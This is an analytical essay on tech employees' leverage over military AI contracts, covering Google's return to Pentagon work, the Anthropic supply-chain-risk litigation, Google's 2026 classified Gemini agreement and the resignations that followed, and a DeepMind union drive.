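None of the surveys questioned the same people before and after the principles were adopted, so they cannot show whether trust rose. All of them also predate ChatGPT, "any lawful use" contracts and the 2026 war in Iran. More recent evidence comes mostly from protests, such as the one at Google in 2026, and people who sign a protest letter are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

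### Why Google came back

Google never completely cut its ties with the military. In November 2021 the New York Times reported that the company was pursuing the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the contract that replaced JEDI. In December 2022 Google won a share of it alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which allowed the four companies to compete for up to $9 billion of work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and that July the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon made AI agreements with eight companies, including Google.

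Lieutenant General Shanahan credited the principles with helping to regain the industry's support. He was well placed to know, but he was also promoting the principles at the time. Google's large contracts came after the Pentagon adopted them, which is consistent with his view but also with several other explanations.

Money is the simplest explanation for Google's return to Pentagon work. The cloud contract was worth far more than Maven, and Google was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. But Google had also expected large military revenues in 2018 and still gave up Maven, so money better explains why it wanted to return than why it felt able to. It may have felt able to partly because general cloud services are less directly tied to drone strikes than image recognition software is, and Google could sell them without breaking its 2018 pledge.

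The war in Ukraine made defence work more respectable in the technology industry, which may have made the later steps in Google's return easier. It cannot have started that return, because the report that Google was pursuing the cloud contract came three months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

When Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited a global contest for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not cite better safeguards at the Pentagon as a reason. China was already a rival in 2018, but by 2025 AI models were much more capable and Google's competitors were also becoming more open to military work.

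American politics may have influenced the timing, since Google changed its policy about two weeks after Trump returned to office. But OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so the industry was already shifting.

Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, doubts that there was much of a rift between technology companies and the military to repair. In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), he searched government records and found thousands of subcontracts linking technology companies to the military and federal law enforcement. Microsoft had more than 5,000 and Google more than 250. Many did not appear in ordinary contract searches because the companies worked through intermediaries, as Google did on Maven. His evidence about the companies' behaviour is strong, but it does not cover what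 their employees thought, and a count of subcontracts does not distinguish office software from targeting tools.

Google dropped its pledge and signed the $200 million contract during the months when the Responsible AI program's Working Council was not meeting. If companies had come back because they trusted the program, they should have hesitated when it faltered. Google may not have known about the lapse, which GAO made public only in 2026. Even so, the company was apparently not watching the program closely or making its cooperation depend on it. The principles may have helped managers answer worried staff, but revenue, competition with China and the behaviour of rival companies explain Google's return better.

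### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The two sides then disputed how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

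Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to yield. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) recounts. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let him exclude Claude from military systems. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

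The Pentagon argued that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working during an operation. Government lawyers added that AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot inspect them as it would inspect hardware. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

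The five principles could not settle this dispute. Anthropic's point about autonomous weapons concerns their reliability, which the principles require DoD to test. But the principles let DoD decide when a system is reliable enough, and Anthropic wanted a contract that took that decision away from the department. The Pentagon was legitimately concerned about depending on a supplier's consent during a war. It could have addressed much of that concern by switching suppliers, and its deal with OpenAI showed that another was available. But replacing software already built into military systems takes longer, and the designation was partly about that software.

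The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising the government and had no "articulable basis" for believing it would sabotage its model. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban on Claude, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under one law.

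On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the main issue was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that it does not. It considered Anthropic's conduct regardless of its reasons, and concluded that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling stayed in effect, so the government-wide ban remained blocked, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military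 work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

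For now, a company that insists on its own limits risks losing more than the contract. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warned that the appeals court's decision creates uncertainty for firms that want to work with the military. Its members have an interest in weaker government powers over contractors, but the incentive it describes is real. Eight companies reached agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026, two months after the designation. Some may have trusted the department's safeguards, and others may have wanted the revenue or feared being treated like Anthropic.

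## What the episode shows about researchers' leverage

Google's staff protested against military AI in 2018 and again in 2026, but management gave way only in 2018. In both years staff could quit, discourage recruits and embarrass the company. But by 2026 the Pentagon had shown that it would punish a company for refusing its terms, and Google's staff had become harder to organise.

### A model of leverage

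Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took a definition of bargaining power from labour economics: a side is strong if it can make a breakdown in talks expensive for its opponent while escaping or bearing its own losses. Applied to a military contract, this implies that a company gives way when:

*expected loss of staff + lost recruits + damage to reputation > value of the contract + penalty for refusing*

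The contract's value includes any later work it is likely to bring. The costs on the left are expected costs, so a threat to quit adds little to them if managers doubt that people will carry it out.

Google expected $15 million from Maven over 18 months, or $10 million a year. AI specialists with little experience could then earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, according to a press report that Belfield cites, so the contract's annual revenue roughly equalled the pay of 20 to 33 of them. If each was worth at least their pay to Google, losing a few dozen would have offset the immediate revenue. Google hoped for much more revenue later, but it faced no government penalty for leaving Maven.

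Belfield thought AI workers had leverage up to 2020 because their skills were scarce, their products needed constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public worry about public opinion. Workers had also shown that they would act together. But few of them belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left. He doubted that these advantages would last, because universities were training more specialists and a larger profession might be less united. He opened the paper by quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who in 2019 advised researchers to "vote with their feet", since they were in short supply.

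Belfield also described employees as "veto players", people who must agree before a change can happen. The government and company managers seem to have thought they could decide on military AI between themselves, and then found that engineers could block it. But engineers have this veto only while a project needs their labour. In June 2018 nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, 2024). By May 2025 Google was offering an air-gapped system authorised for classified military data, and customers could run Gemini at the Top Secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The nine engineers may have delayed Google but did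 not stop it. Once Google had a general-purpose model and a secure system to run it on, it needed much less new work from objectors than it had for Maven.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide workplace disputes over AI into three steps: someone identifies a harm, management decides how to handle it, and the company and its workers respond. Workers turn to collective action when they disagree with what happened at one of these steps. Of the 25 such actions the pair found from 2010 to 2020, ten opposed specific contracts. We can't calculate a reliable success rate from these cases because they include only actions reported in the press, mostly in English. Under this model, classified work is a particular problem for employees because they can't see the network and so can't identify harms there.

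### Google's classified contract

In January 2026, DeepMind's managers told staff to expect more Pentagon agreements, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing an agreement without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about ten people who were hard to replace, or even one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

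About 250 staff at DeepMind and Google Research signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. In March, Dean and 18 people from DeepMind signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times then reported that the brief had added to some officials' fears that Google might back out of military work again. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the DeepMind signatories, and he believes this contributed to the Pentagon's hesitation.

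Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. The body could delay a deal for at most ten days, but Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report if management had overruled it. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner never received an evaluation, and senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms.

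In late April more than 600 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified work. The signatories included more than 18 senior staff, some of them vice presidents. They argued that harmful uses could occur on classified networks "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. Google signed the agreement on Monday 27 April, hours after the letter became public, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

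The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto a use and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance that Google's did not, but cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that protection.

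A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. Management replied in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. The researcher said Google had never clearly told staff about the contract, and some did not know the letter existed.

Several people resigned:

- **Alex Turner** left after the signing and published his account in July.
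- **René Mayrhofer**, a director of Android security, announced his departure in June. He told colleagues he hoped Google's leaders would rediscover their moral compass, as Stenlund (2026), in *Google-chef lämnar i protest*, reported.
- **Andreas Kirsch**, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified use.
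- **Sofia Liguori**, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, left on 20 October. She had stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She also objected to Google's work for Israel's military.

The BBC reported that other staff had left or were about to, but gave no total. Google kept the contract and told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and offers employees safe ways to raise concerns.

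Dean left in August along with several other prominent researchers, and Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. Turner had thought that losing Dean might change Google's mind, but Dean's departure did not test this because Google had signed the contract three months earlier. His departure may also have been unrelated to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, links the turmoil at DeepMind to problems with its models and working conditions, and Turner acknowledges that no public information ties Dean's departure to the contract.

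### Signatories as a share of the workforce

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in its annual filings that it had about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give the Microsoft figures, which concern a 2019 protest over army headsets.

| Protest | Signatories | Workforce | Share | Did the company give up the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
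| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | nearly 4,000 | about 80,000 | 5% | Yes, when it expired |
| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | 290 | more than 130,000 | 0.2% | No |
| Google, classified contract, 2026 | about 1,000 | about 190,000 | 0.5% | No |

The 2026 letter would have needed about 9,500 signatures to match the 2018 share. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 2026 count of 1,000 dates from about a week after the letter became public, while the Maven letter had circulated for more than a month when it neared 4,000 signatures.

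A percentage also gives everyone equal weight, although some people are much harder to replace. In April 2018 only 50 academics announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. The academics' collaboration was valuable to the university, and it may have given up little by making the promise.

The dozen or so people who quit Google over Maven were about 0.015% of its workforce, too few to do much damage by themselves. Publicity had more effect. Research summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) credits workers and the media together with influencing Google's managers: employees leaked the project to reporters, then used the coverage to build support for their letter.

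### Why the outcome changed

Nolan interviewed a former Google employee with the same surname, Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven. She said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. This helps explain why ordinary engineers might hesitate to protest. The explanation applies less to leading AI researchers, who, according to Turner, often move to a rival lab for a large bonus.

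Laura Nolan also said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Employees could still organise within DeepMind, where Turner posted in a discussion channel and privately approached colleagues who had reacted with a heart, but reaching the rest of Google was harder. Fear probably kept some people quiet too. Liguori told the BBC that staff were afraid of retaliation and that, in principle, she could never criticise Google for the rest of her life (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, in Chinese). Together these pressures probably explain part of the fall in signatures.

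Maven had an end date, so Google could satisfy protesters by not renewing it. In 2026, the company signed a new agreement within hours of the letter's publication. Giving in after that would have meant withdrawing from the agreement, with a customer that already doubted Google's reliability.

OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, which made Google's deal look more normal and left unhappy staff with fewer places to go. The Pentagon announced its agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia on 1 May, four days after Google signed, so those agreements may have helped Google defend its decision but do not readily explain it. Competitors had also been willing to work on Maven, and Google still left the project.

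Google's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 13 times what it expected to receive from Maven. But that was at most about 0.05% of Alphabet's revenue that year, which was about $400 billion. The prospect of future government work probably mattered more to Google than the immediate payment.

The threat of punishment changed the most between the two protests. Google signed eight weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so its managers had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Turner had warned managers that Google was vulnerable to similar pressure because it had many government contracts and was fighting antitrust cases.

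The threat explains why Google did not refuse, but not why it accepted terms that appear weaker than OpenAI's. Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year before the Anthropic dispute, so its managers, besides fearing the consequences of refusal, probably wanted the work. To win in 2026, staff would have had to threaten Google with much greater losses than in 2018, and fewer people were willing to join them.

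### Microsoft, OpenAI and the union drive

Microsoft's case shows that protests could fail even when the government was not threatening anyone. In February 2019, 290 employees demanded that the company cancel a $479 million army contract for headsets that they said would "increase lethality", but Microsoft kept it. The protest was smaller than the Maven protest, and the contract was worth far more. Microsoft also depends more on business and government customers than Google does, and Belfield expected such companies to care less about public opinion.

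About 250 Microsoft employees had a partial success the following year, when they sent a letter asking the company to end its contract with Seattle's police. Microsoft ignored that demand but restricted police use of its facial recognition software within weeks. The letter was only one source of pressure, since mass protests against police violence were taking place at the time.

OpenAI made its Pentagon deal in February 2026, after publicly supporting Anthropic's limits. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and users boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The protest affected the terms, but OpenAI still worked with the Pentagon. Google's contract attracted less attention, perhaps because it came two months later and the public had grown used to such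 deals.

DeepMind's British staff are seeking more permanent leverage. On 12 November 2026, after talks on voluntary recognition failed, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition. A union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The same month, Google let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of entry (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

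The ballot would cover about 1,200 people in London according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), or roughly 1,000 according to Bot Mutiny. Organisers want a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that would let militaries automate killing. Winning the ballot would address the lack of unions that Belfield identified as a weakness, but it would not automatically secure the right to refuse. Compulsory recognition under Britain's 1992 trade union law covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so bargaining over anything else would need Google's agreement. Even with the right to refuse, staff could not control how the Pentagon uses a finished model.

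### What protests can achieve

The 2018 protest ended Google's part in Maven, but other companies carried on the program. Employees have the most power over their own employer. To stop a program, they would need every capable supplier to refuse, and Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon even if Google had not. He still thinks that showing independence earlier might have helped Google form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic.

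Protesters had a limited effect on government policy. The Maven protest helped prompt the Pentagon's ethics principles, but by 2026 the department was demanding contracts with fewer limits set by companies. Belfield credits researchers' international campaigning with helping to put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda, partly through a 2015 open letter that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. The campaign had not produced a ban when he wrote in 2020.

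### Staying or leaving

Hassabis argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and that involving people with good judgement in decisions matters more than formal controls. Turner replied that Hassabis had been involved in all of these contracts, yet the classified deal contained no binding limits. Turner acknowledged that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot check.

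Some evidence favours staying. Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract in 2026, which Turner took as a sign that its ethics review sometimes works. But he noted that reviewers can judge a drone project because they know its purpose, whereas an "any lawful use" contract gives them no particular use to judge. The court brief for Anthropic is a stronger example. It worried Pentagon officials because some signatories still worked at Google and might disrupt a future contract, which former employees could not have done.

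On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the opposite case in an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed staff concerned about AI safety in general, not only those who object to military work. Leaving deprives a company of labour and ends a person's part in work they think is wrong. Turner adds that people who signed the 2018 weapons pledge and then stayed have taught governments and companies that such promises mean little.

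The main practical objection to leaving is that the company keeps its contract but loses the employees who opposed it. If their replacements care less about military use, the next protest will be weaker. This objection matters less to someone who leaves for reasons of conscience, as Liguori did, than to someone who hopes to change the company.

A threat to leave is most useful before the company signs a deal, when managers can still avoid the loss. Such threats are hard to coordinate. Turner feared that Google could break up a group by offering its senior members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million each, which would make the others doubt that anyone would leave, so he relied on Dean alone. He infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, so it remains unknown whether one irreplaceable researcher could have stopped the deal.
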